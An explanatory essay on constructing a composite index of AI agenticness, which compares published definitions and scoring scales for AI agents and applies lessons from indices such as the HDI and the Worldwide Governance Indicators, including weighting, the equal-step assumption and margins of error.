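# Building an Index of AI Agenticness: Lessons from Composite Indicators

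## What a composite index is and what agenticness means

A composite indicator, or composite index, is one score calculated from several measurements. Governments, international bodies and journalists use such scores to compare qualities that no single measurement captures, like how developed a country is or how well its government works. AI researchers have recently begun to describe AI systems by their agenticness, the degree to which a system pursues complex goals in varied environments with little direct supervision. Most split agenticness into several parts. Anyone who combines measurements of these parts into one score has built a composite index, and faces problems that statisticians have debated for decades.

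The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates for countries. It is the geometric mean of scores for life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. UNDP warns on its *Human Development Index (HDI)* page that the index covers only part of human development and leaves out inequality, poverty and human security, among other things.

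The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which the World Bank first published in 1999, score more than 200 economies using survey answers and expert judgement from 35 sources. They consist of six composites, including rule of law and control of corruption, which the World Bank's team declines to merge. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that an overall index would be too broad to interpret meaningfully. Many sources also feed more than one of the six composites, so part of the correlation between them comes from shared inputs.

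### From measurements to a score

The usual way to get from many measurements to one score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the components (the measurements that go into the index), normalized to a common scale. The nominal weights w₁ to wₙ are each zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose an index has two components, each scored from 0 to 10. System P scores 8 on the first and 4 on the second, while System Q scores 5 and 6. At equal weights, P gets 6 and Q gets 5.5, so P leads. If the first component's weight drops to 0.3 and the second's rises to 0.7, P falls to 5.2 and Q rises to 5.7, so Q leads. With w as the first component's weight, P's score is 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w, and Q's is 5w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − w. Both systems score 5.6 when w = 0.4, and Q leads when w is lower.

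Neither system changed during that calculation. P is three points ahead on the first component and two points behind on the second, so the ranking depends entirely on whether three points on the first are worth more than two points on the second. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that weights in a sum are trade-offs, although the people who choose them usually think of them as statements of importance. For some pairs of systems, changing the weights can't reverse the ranking. If Q had scored 5 and 4, P would have matched it on one component and beaten it on the other, so no choice of weights would put Q ahead. This relation is called dominance.

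Weighting is one part of a longer job. The OECD Handbook sets out ten steps:

1. **Theoretical framework.** Define the thing to measure and its parts, and set criteria for what goes in.
2. **Data selection.** Pick components for relevance, soundness and coverage, and write down the weaknesses of each.
3. **Imputation of missing data.** Estimate the gaps, and report how reliable each estimate is.
4. **Multivariate analysis.** Check which components move together, and whether that pattern fits the framework.
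5. **Normalization.** Put the components on a common scale, and watch for extreme values that distort it.
6. **Weighting and aggregation.** Choose the weights and the rule for combining, and decide how far a high score on one component may offset a low score on another.
7. **Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.** Recalculate the index under other plausible choices, and find out which choices move the ranks most.
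8. **Back to the data.** Break the scores down again to see which components drive them.
9. **Links to other indicators.** Compare the index with existing measures of related things.
10. **Visualization.** Present the results clearly, since the choice of chart can change how people read them.

The Handbook's motto for the first step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and its model example is gross domestic product (GDP). Economists have spent some fifty years developing the framework behind GDP, and its weights reflect the relative prices of goods and services. The framework for agenticness is a few years old, and there are no prices to base its weights on.

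### Three definitions of agenticness

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still finds no standard definition of an agent, and notes that two leading AI companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that independently do tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Three earlier papers treat agency as a matter of degree, as an index must, rather than as a yes-or-no question.

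One of them came from OpenAI in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define agenticness as how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals, in complex environments, with limited direct supervision. They break this into four components:

- *Goal complexity* is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject.
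- *Environmental complexity* concerns the setting: how many domains, stakeholders and tools it involves, and over how long a time. A program that plays every board game expertly outranks one that plays only chess.
- *Adaptability* is how well the system copes with novel or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based phone menu.
- *Independent execution* is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than one that needs a driver throughout.

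Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality and from performance on a given task. In practice they are hard to separate, because "how wide a range of goals" sounds a lot like generality, and judging whether a system "reliably" achieves its goals is difficult without looking at its performance.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, start from the relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who carries it out. They name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, "particularly in combination". *Underspecification* is how far a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions. *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world with no human in between. *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if designed to achieve a particular quantifiable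 objective. *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead. In their example, a user doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes everything down, whereas a more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself.

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off that list. They say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three, so it blurs distinctions they want to keep. Their example is factory robots, many of which run for long stretches with no operator but affect only the product in front of them. They consider such robots highly autonomous but say they have no agency.

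*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores AI agents on four components, each from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction, with levels adapted from those for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. *Goal complexity* runs from having no goal, through breaking goals into subgoals, to generating new goals. *Generality* runs from a single task to the whole range of human cognitive work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list the four scores in an agency profile and do not add them up. A Waymo self-driving car, for example, gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality.

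Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do add scores within efficacy, though. An agent's efficacy level comes from a grid that combines how much it can change its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact) with the kind of environment (simulated, mediated by humans, or physical). Each step along either side adds one level, so an agent with constrained impact in a physical environment ties at 3 with an agent of intermediate impact in a mediated one. The grid is already a small composite index with equal weights, except that an agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. They accept that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting. The grid also has a gap, because software that executes market trades by itself is neither "mediated" (acting through people) nor "physical" (handling tangible objects).

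The table sets the three lists side by side. The matches are approximate.

| What it tracks | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without a human | Independent execution | Directness of impact | Autonomy |
| Effect on the world | No component | Directness of impact (whether a human stands in between, not the size of the effect) | Efficacy |
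| Difficulty of the goal | Goal complexity | No component (goal-directedness concerns having an objective, however easy) | Goal complexity |
| Planning over time | Part of environmental complexity | Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity |
| Acting on loose instructions | Part of the overall definition | Underspecification | Part of autonomy and of the top level of goal complexity |
| Coping with surprises | Adaptability | No component | Part of goal complexity |
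| Breadth | Part of goal complexity and environmental complexity | No component | Generality |

Only the first row has a separate component in every column. Components with the same name can also differ in meaning. Shavit and colleagues include the range of goals in "goal complexity", while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put range under generality and use "goal complexity" for planning, subgoals and trade-offs. Lassiter and Bent use a fourth list, with five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent, has no close match in the table.

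These differences change scores. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a welding robot in a car factory might get 4 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, and 1 each for goal complexity and generality. An equal-weight average gives it 2.25 out of 5, which makes it a middling agent. Chan and colleagues would say it has no agency. The disagreement is partly over which components count and partly over how to combine them, since in a weighted sum the robot's autonomy raises its score however little else it has.

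### What exactly gets the score

An AI model can have many agency profiles, unlike a country, which has one life expectancy in a given year. This is because much of what these definitions describe depends on what people add to the model after training. Shavit and colleagues observe that developers already raise language models' agenticness by adding tools such as code execution, which helps with independent execution, and web browsing, which helps with adaptability.

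They also distinguish three parties who shape how an agent operates. The model developer trains the underlying model. The system deployer connects it to tools, writes its standing instructions and builds the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it goals. Their example is a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the app's maker share the deployer's role, and the customer is the user. The app's maker could change the assistant's independent execution without changing GPT-4, by choosing whether it must ask before sending invitations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect the same model's profile to vary hugely with its environment and tools. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and the same model could be used in both.

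*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. If that is right, developers can release a very capable model with little autonomy, and a benchmark of its skills will not measure its autonomy.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes between what an agent's design makes possible, what its permissions allow, and what it actually does. It compares the agent to an office worker who has full administrator access but, by policy, does only a few everyday tasks. Similarly, an agent may be able to rewrite its own configuration while its permissions and behavior stay at the lowest level. The paper grades agents by capability because permissions and monitoring cannot be guaranteed to keep an agent from using its full capability. A safety regulator might well agree, but a company deciding how closely to supervise a tool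 it has already locked down would probably care more about permissions.

The score therefore applies to a model together with its tools, permissions and deployment, and all four need to be reported with it. The score also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a modified agent counts as a different agent, leave the question open, and suggest regularly reappraising each deployment.

### Why people want a single number

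Most of the demand for a single score comes from people who have to set a threshold. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which concerns agents built on large language models (LLMs), proposes limits on agency in particular domains, overall agency ceilings, and insurance priced on agency. All of these are simplest to specify if agency is one quantity. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates to developers describing how an agent behaves. The OECD Handbook also notes that the public often finds one score easier to interpret than many separate ones, and quotes the view that a bottom line attracts the media and, through them, policy makers. Those the Handbook calls non-aggregators would stop at a good list of components because they regard the weights as arbitrary. For AI agents, that would mean publishing a profile of the components without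 combining them. This could work for a regulator, which can cap each component separately. An insurer needs a single premium, but with enough claims data it could estimate how each component affects losses instead of choosing the weights itself.

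## Published scores of AI agency and how they are calculated

Some published attempts to score AI agency give a profile of separate ratings without combining them into a total. Another proposes a formula that has not been applied to a real system. A third averages ratings for named products, and its author built the product that ranked first.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define six levels for each of their four components. Efficacy levels come from the grid of impact and environment. The other three scales run as follows:

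| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task by itself | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
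| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does every task in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All domains of human cognitive work |

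They then score four systems: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program; ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo car. The levels below come from the paper's April 2025 version.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
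| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each row comes with a paragraph explaining its scores. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without help, though people still start and end the games and handle technical problems. It gets 1 for efficacy because it can only change a simulated board. ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude also acts mostly through its readers, but it scores one level higher because it can send requests directly to other software. The Waymo car gets 4 for efficacy because it drives in real traffic and can't undo its actions.

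Some of the levels seem inconsistent with the definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level for splitting a complex goal into subgoals. But they also say it lacks the reasoning needed to break up a request once the goal is complex enough. A stricter rater could reasonably give it a 2.

They use each component to answer a different question about oversight, which is a good reason to keep the four scores separate. Autonomy bears on how closely to monitor an agent. Periodic review may be enough at level 1, while level 4 may call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Efficacy bears on how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how people can check that the agent is doing what they want. People can compare a summarizer's output with human-written summaries, but there is no such simple test for an agent that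 makes long plans and trades off competing values. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough. A regulator who knew only the total would need the component scores to make any of these decisions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest ways to replace judgement with measurement. For efficacy they mention empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Their version runs from 0 to 1. An agent below 0.33 has constrained impact, one from 0.33 up to 0.67 has intermediate impact, and one above that has comprehensive impact. For goal complexity they suggest looking at how long a task takes a human. They don't apply either measure to the four systems.

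### The Autonomous Agency Scale

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026), an independent researcher, calculates averages to assess whether a system acts when nobody has asked it to. The AI evaluator METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. A model could do very well on METR's measure and still do nothing until someone prompts it, and Presgraves would call that model minimally agentic. It could be highly agentic by Shavit and colleagues' definition, which is based on achieving complex goals with little supervision, regardless of who came up with the goals.

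The scale has seven components:

- *Cognitive autonomy*: processing information and producing ideas without a prompt.
- *Temporal persistence*: keeping memory and identity from one session to the next.
- *Environmental agency*: noticing its surroundings, adapting to them and using tools.
- *Social agency*: starting contact with people, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries.
- *Creative agency*: making and publishing new work on its own initiative.
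- *Self-awareness*: modelling its own abilities and states.
- *Goal formation*: breaking down tasks, planning ahead and setting its own objectives.

Each component gets a level from 0 to 5. At level 0, a system is dormant, at 1 it responds to explicit triggers, and at 2 it follows preset rules or schedules. At 3 it adapts to context, at 4 it initiates actions based on its own internal state, and at 5 it sets and revises its own goals. Each component has a yes-or-no test for every level above 0. For goal formation, level 3 requires a system to adapt its subgoals in pursuit of an assigned objective, and level 4 requires it to pursue long-term objectives of its own.

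Presgraves scores every component twice, once for periods when a user has engaged the system in a task or conversation and once for idle periods. Each of the two overall scores is a plain average:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇) / 7

The two averages stay separate. Merging them would require a weight for the time a system spends in each state, which Presgraves considers an open problem.

To reach level 4 when idle, a system has to pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes all prompts, schedules and outside events and sees whether the system still does anything. Scheduled work counts as level 2, and a response to an outside event counts as level 3. Systems with an internal clock are harder to classify. A program that posts a quote every hour is following a schedule. But Presgraves passes a program that wakes up regularly and does whatever its internal state produces, reasoning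 that the clock supplies only computing time and the content comes from the system.

In the table, each cell gives the engaged level and then the idle level.

| Component | Airi v2.x | Hermes Agent | Manus 1.6 Max | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Apple Siri | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 4/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1/0 | 1/2 |
| Temporal persistence | 4/4 | 2/2 | 2/1 | 1/0 | 2/2 | 2/1 |
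| Environmental agency | 4/4 | 4/2 | 4/0 | 4/0 | 3/0 | 2/0 |
| Social agency | 4/4 | 1/1 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/0 | 1/1 |
| Creative agency | 4/4 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/0 | 1/2 |
| Self-awareness | 3/3 | 2/2 | 2/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 |
| Goal formation | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/0 | 3/0 | 2/0 | 2/0 |
| Engaged average | 3.71 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Idle average | 3.86 | 1.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

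Airi is a companion that runs continuously. Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are agents that people give tasks to, and Siri and ChatGPT are consumer assistants.

The three task agents have nearly the same engaged average, and all of them score lower when idle. Presgraves attributes all their idle points to scheduled activity, such as Hermes's nightly self-improvement cycle. ChatGPT ranks last when engaged but third when idle, because it can do research overnight and run scheduled tasks. Reporting the two scores separately seems useful to me, even if one disputes the individual levels, because an insurer or employer would want to know whether a tool does anything when no one is using it.

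The averages look more exact than they are. With seven components, a change of one level on one component moves an average by 0.14. The engaged averages of Manus and Claude Code differ by this amount, because the two systems differ only on temporal persistence. The engaged averages of Siri and ChatGPT also differ by 0.14, because those systems differ only on environmental agency.

A bigger problem with Airi's first place is that Presgraves developed Airi and did all the scoring alone, so nobody knows whether a second rater would agree. The evidence was also uneven. Presgraves used Airi directly for about eleven months, but scored the other five systems from documentation, published system prompts and product behavior as of May 2026, and labels those scores provisional. The paper discloses all of this and concedes that the scale was developed alongside the systems it was first meant to score,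 so high scores may partly reflect that fit. This is plausible because the components include starting conversations and reading emotions, which are central to a companion but of little use to a coding tool.

Presgraves rescored all six systems on July 7, 2026, and nine days later raised Airi's idle level for goal formation from 3 to 4, citing features released in June. Before that, Airi's idle and engaged averages were both 3.71. This one judgement is the only reason Airi's idle average is higher than its engaged average, which the paper points out is true of no other system.

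Airi's idle levels also depend on the argument about clocks. Presgraves says a rater who rejects that argument would cap the affected levels at 2. If all six of Airi's idle 4s fell to 2, its idle average would drop from 3.86 to 2.14. Airi's average would still be higher than Hermes's, but by 0.29 instead of 2.

### Whether the steps between levels are equal

Averaging levels treats every step on a scale as the same size. Presgraves acknowledges that nobody has shown this to be true. Later calculations assume equal steps only for illustration.

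Adding up levels assumes that every step between levels counts equally, and this assumption can decide a ranking. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, Waymo's levels add up to 14 and Claude's to 13. Claude is ahead only on generality, where it has 3 and Waymo has 2. The step from 2 to 3 takes a system from closely related tasks, such as board games, to several quite different domains. If that step is worth more than two ordinary steps, Claude has the higher total.

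*Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications*, a review of robots that run on language models, rates systems high, moderate or low on autonomy, goal-directed behavior, adaptability and decision-making. VADER, a robot that asks a human or another robot for help when it gets stuck, scores high on goal-directed behavior, low on adaptability, and moderate on autonomy and decision-making. To average these ratings, someone would first have to decide whether moderate lies halfway between low and high.

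### The AAI-Index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, starts from test results instead of levels. The title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. The Autonomous AI Index, or AAI-Index, has ten components:

| Component | What it measures | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions the agent takes without interruption, up to a cap | 1 |
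| Generality | Share of task families in which its average quality passes a threshold | 1 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes, relative to a target | 1 |
| Memory | How slowly it forgets and how much it can retrieve | 1 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools it uses, and its success when their interfaces change | 1 |
| Self-revision | Improvement from changes it makes to itself | 1.5 |
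| Sociality | Improvement from letting several agents cooperate on the same budget | 1 |
| Embodiment | A robot's success rate, safety, and agreement between simulation and reality | 0.5 |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the probabilities it states | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks per dollar at a set quality | 1 |

In Chojecki's example of self-revision, an agent adds a new search index to itself, and its score on a retrieval test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, the score of a frozen control system rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The agent gets credit for the difference between the two gains, 0.04. Chojecki then multiplies this by the share of the work the agent did without people, 0.9 in this case, to get 0.036.

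A raw result r becomes a component score x between 0 and 1:

x = (r − L) / (U − L), cut off at 0 and 1

L is a strong baseline, for example a well-tuned agent with a single language model, and U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. The index is the weighted geometric mean of the ten scores:

AAI-Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

W is the sum of the weights, which is 10 by default. For software agents, Chojecki sets the weight of embodiment to 0 and raises the weights of planning, memory and tool economy to 1.25 each. Chojecki describes this as redistributing embodiment's weight of 0.5, although the three increases add up to 0.75.

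Chojecki's advice on reporting is more useful than the weights. Evaluators should publish L and U and keep them fixed for as long as a leaderboard runs. Otherwise a system's score could change even if its performance had not. They should also give a confidence interval, which they can get from the spread of the index across repeated random samples of the tasks and runs. They should always show the raw results next to the rescaled ones. Neither table of levels above has a confidence interval.

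Because the formula multiplies the components, a zero on any one of them makes the whole index zero. Chojecki intends this as a penalty for lopsided systems. The paper also sorts systems into levels, from AAI-0 for fixed automation and AAI-1 for basic language-model agents up to AAI-4 for full artificial general intelligence, with a further level for superintelligence. But self-revision is zero by definition at AAI-0 and AAI-1, so every system at those two levels has an index of 0, and the index can't distinguish a scripted office bot from an agent that browses the web and writes code.

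*Building an Index of AI Agenticness: Lessons from Composite Indicators* doesn't score any real systems. It includes a table of invented numbers to show what a report might look like, but the totals don't follow the paper's formula. A scripted bot with zeros for self-revision and sociality gets 0.13, and a basic language-model agent with a zero for self-revision gets 0.40, when the formula gives 0 for both. The totals aren't consistently plain averages either. The agent's nine listed scores average 0.40, but the bot's average 0.23.

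A system's level depends on its component scores as well as its index. Chojecki sets separate minimums for the components. AAI-3, for instance, requires at least 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for sociality. The requirements that use the index mainly concern how it changes over time. To reach AAI-2, a system must raise its own index for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must also keep at least 80% of its starting index for seven days while the software around it changes and no human repairs it.

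### Directories, databases and separate measurements

A product directory explains in *How Agenticness Works* that it uses AI to score tools from 0 to 4 on eight components, adds the scores for a total out of 32, and uses the total to assign one of six levels. Safety controls add points, so better human oversight can raise a tool's agenticness score.

The AI Agent Index, despite its name, is a database with no overall score. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) record 45 fields of information on each of 30 systems, including the system's level of autonomy, and use a test of agency to decide which systems to include. A system must be able to do most tasks independently, which corresponds to level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. It must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a high-level goal. It must also have write access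 to a computer, choose its own tools, and handle loose instructions and new tasks.

A candidate has to pass all four parts of the test, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Staufer and colleagues also exclude products that work in only one domain. A Waymo car therefore couldn't qualify, even though its levels add up to the highest total in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table.

Lassiter and Bent match each of their five dimensions to existing metrics and benchmarks. Even a single metric can contain weights. The Tool Dexterity Index, which AlShikh and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives an agent +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the sum by the number of opportunities. An agent that used tools well six times out of ten, misused them twice and ignored a better one twice would score 0.3. Under this formula, misuse counts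 as twice as bad as ignoring a better tool. That may be reasonable for an agent that looks up train times, but it is probably too lenient for one that can delete files.

All of these scores rely on what a system does or on what its developer says about it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes to measure agency from inside the model, using representation engineering (reading and adjusting a neural network's internal activity). The proposed measure has three components: how rigid the system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. This approach could reveal tendencies that a short test would miss, but it would not capture any agency that a deployment's tools and permissions add.

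## Choosing components and scoring them reliably

Published scores of AI agency differ in what they include. Chojecki's index counts tasks completed per dollar, Presgraves's scale counts starting conversations, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has no component for either. The OECD Handbook puts the theoretical framework first because builders need some basis for deciding what to include. It recommends starting from what is desirable to measure rather than from what data are available. Later steps can't correct a mistake in the framework. For example, sensitivity analysis can show how much a ranking depends on tasks per dollar, but not whether cost is relevant to agenticness.

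The Handbook also recommends that builders decide whether they are measuring inputs, processes or outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending (an input) to the number of new products (an output). If the aim is to measure innovation performance, the index should include only the number of new products. An AI agent's inputs include its memory and its connections to tools, while the tasks it finishes without help are an output. An index that adds them together gives an agent a higher score for having fifty tools, even if it can't use them.

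When the right data don't exist, index builders have to use a proxy. The Handbook suggests counting employees who have access to a computer when nobody has counted those who use one. For agents, the number of tools available is a similar proxy for the number used. An index builder with usage logs from even a few deployments could check how closely the two match.

### Mashup indices and their defenders

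In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) defines a mashup index as one whose producer is limited only by the available data when choosing variables and weights. GDP is not a mashup index, because economic theory determines its contents and weights. Ravallion's examples include the HDI, the World Bank's Doing Business index and a *Newsweek* ranking of the world's best countries. Finland came first in that ranking and Ravallion's own country, Australia, came fourth, but Ravallion admits to having little idea what that means.

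The complaint is partly about honesty, because some producers cite a theory that doesn't determine what they did. The HDI's producers cite Amartya Sen's work on human capabilities, yet the HDI includes income, which Sen questions as a measure of welfare. Without a clear concept, nobody can judge whether a component is a good choice. Ravallion also doubts that adding the components up is very useful, since a government that wants to act on an index has to look at them separately anyway. By this definition, any agenticness index built today would be a mashup, because the competing lists of components come with no theory for choosing between them.

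Sabina Alkire, who created the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) with Maria Emma Santos, answered an earlier version of this criticism on Duncan Green's Oxfam blog, in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby* (2010). The MPI counts a household as poor if it is deprived in enough respects at once. Alkire points out that separate statistics can't show this overlap. A country could report that three in ten people lack enough food and three in ten children don't attend school without showing whether the same families have both problems. Users can also break the MPI down into its parts, and its weights are public and open to challenge.

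The point about overlap also applies to AI. If a third of agents run without approval and a third can spend money, a regulator needs to know how many do both. But a table with one row per agent would show that too, so the argument supports collecting all the components for each system more than it supports adding them up. Alkire also concedes part of Ravallion's case by saying that the MPI has just three dimensions only because data is lacking. The Oxford group behind the index wanted to add violence, informal work, disempowerment and isolation.

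Choosing components by convenience also makes an index easier to game once people care about the ranking. Ravallion recounts talking to a cabinet minister whose president had demanded a quick improvement in the country's Doing Business rank. The minister picked the key indicators and raised the rank with a few simple legal changes, but admitted that they were unlikely to do much for development. An AI developer could similarly game a component that records whether the documentation mentions an approval step. A component that records how often the agent stops for approval would be harder to game.

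### Parts of agenticness and signs of it

Some measurements capture properties that cause or constitute agenticness, and others merely reflect it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing a measurement while everything else stays the same. If a deployer lets an agent send emails without asking, the agent becomes more agentic, so freedom from approval is part of agenticness. If a panel of experts becomes more impressed with AI and raises all its ratings, the agents haven't changed, so the ratings only reflect agenticness.

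This affects which measurements a builder should keep:

- **Parts don't have to agree with each other.** A Waymo car has high autonomy and low generality, and there is nothing wrong with either score. Leaving out generality because it doesn't track autonomy would change the subject of the index.
- **Signs of the same part should agree.** If two expert panels rate the same agent's autonomy very differently, at least one has probably made an error. Dropping one panel costs some precision but leaves the definition alone.

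The Handbook lists the difference between "effect and cause indicators" among the topics for future editions. Builders of governance indices have often ignored this difference, and *Measuring governance: Implications of conceptual choices* criticizes them for mixing the causes, characteristics and consequences of governance. Consequences are especially tempting to include in an AI index because some are easy to count. Staufer and colleagues found known security incidents or reported concerns for 8 of the 30 products in their AI Agent Index. Those counts depend on how many people use a product and how many researchers examine it, as well as on how agentic it is. Chojecki's tasks per dollar has a similar problem because it halves when a provider doubles its price, even though the agent is no less agentic.

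A sensible design would therefore take a short list of components from the definition and estimate each one from several indicators. The WGI work roughly this way, using a statistical model to estimate each of the six dimensions.

### Estimating a hidden quantity from noisy sources

The WGI's method is called an unobserved components model. "Component" here means the hidden thing that the sources are trying to measure, such as control of corruption. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the calculation for one dimension goes like this:

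1. Rescale the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1, and average the questions from the same source. Each source then supplies one reading, however many questions it asked.
2. Treat each reading as the hidden quantity plus an error, on the source's own scale: y = α + β(g + ε). Here y is the reading, g is the hidden quantity and ε is the error. The numbers α and β describe where the source's scale starts and how stretched it is.
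3. Estimate α, β and the variance of the error, σ², for each source. Sources that agree closely with the others get a small σ².
4. Convert every reading to the common scale, as (y − α)/β.
5. Combine the converted readings, giving each source the weight (1/σ²) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources).

The 1 in the denominator comes from assuming that the hidden quantity has a variance of 1 across countries. The standard error of the result is 1 divided by the square root of that denominator.

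Suppose a builder uses this method to score an AI agent's autonomy. A laboratory test has an error variance of 0.5, an expert panel has 1, and the developer's documentation has 2. The readings are already on the common scale, where the average agent scores 0.

| Source | Error variance | 1/σ² | Weight | Reading | Weight × reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
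| Expert panel | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Developer's documentation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 0.78 | | 0.90 |

The denominator is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, so the test's weight is 2/4.5, or 0.44. The estimate is 0.90, while a plain average of the readings would be 1.2. The standard error is 1/√4.5, or 0.47. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 0.13 and 1.67, within 1.64 standard errors of the estimate.

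The weights add up to 0.78 instead of 1. The remaining 0.22 effectively goes to the average agent's score of 0, which pulls the estimate toward the middle. The pull is stronger when there are fewer sources. With only the documentation, the weight on its reading would be 0.33 and the standard error would be 0.82, so a product whose documentation gave a high autonomy reading of 1.8 would score just 0.6. This is a reasonable best guess, but a regulator should be careful with it, since little-known agents would look average simply because nobody had tested them.

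The model also assumes that sources make independent errors, since its accuracy estimates rely on agreement between sources. Take two sources with error variances of 1. If their errors are independent, the standard error is 0.58. If one has copied the other, they amount to one source and the standard error should be 0.71, but the model would report a smaller one. Jiang and colleagues try to limit this problem by excluding sources that compile other people's ratings, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. *Measuring governance: Why do errors matter?* (Tarverdi and Magnusson, 2020) allowed errors to be correlated within clusters of sources and got significantly different WGI estimates. Raters of AI agents often read the same launch post and system card, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

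Using the model to merge autonomy, generality and goal complexity into one score would be a mistake, because it would mean treating all three as signs of a single hidden quantity and real differences between them as noise. Ravallion makes the same point about components that measure distinct things, and still classes the WGI as mashup indices because it is unclear what their estimated parameters mean.

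### What the margins of error rule out

The WGI include a margin of error with every score, so readers can see how many comparisons the data support. Even with 35 sources to draw on, Jiang and colleagues could statistically distinguish only 55% of country pairs on political stability and 69% on rule of law for 2024.

Changes over time are even harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024, 54% of WGI scores rose and 46% fell, but only about 7% rose and 6% fell by enough that the margins of error for the two years didn't overlap. Non-overlap is a strict test. In the autonomy example, two agents with the same three sources would need estimates more than 1.55 apart to pass it, whereas a direct test of the difference at the same 90% level would require a gap of 1.09. Both gaps are large on a scale where nearly all WGI scores fall between −2.5 and 2.5.

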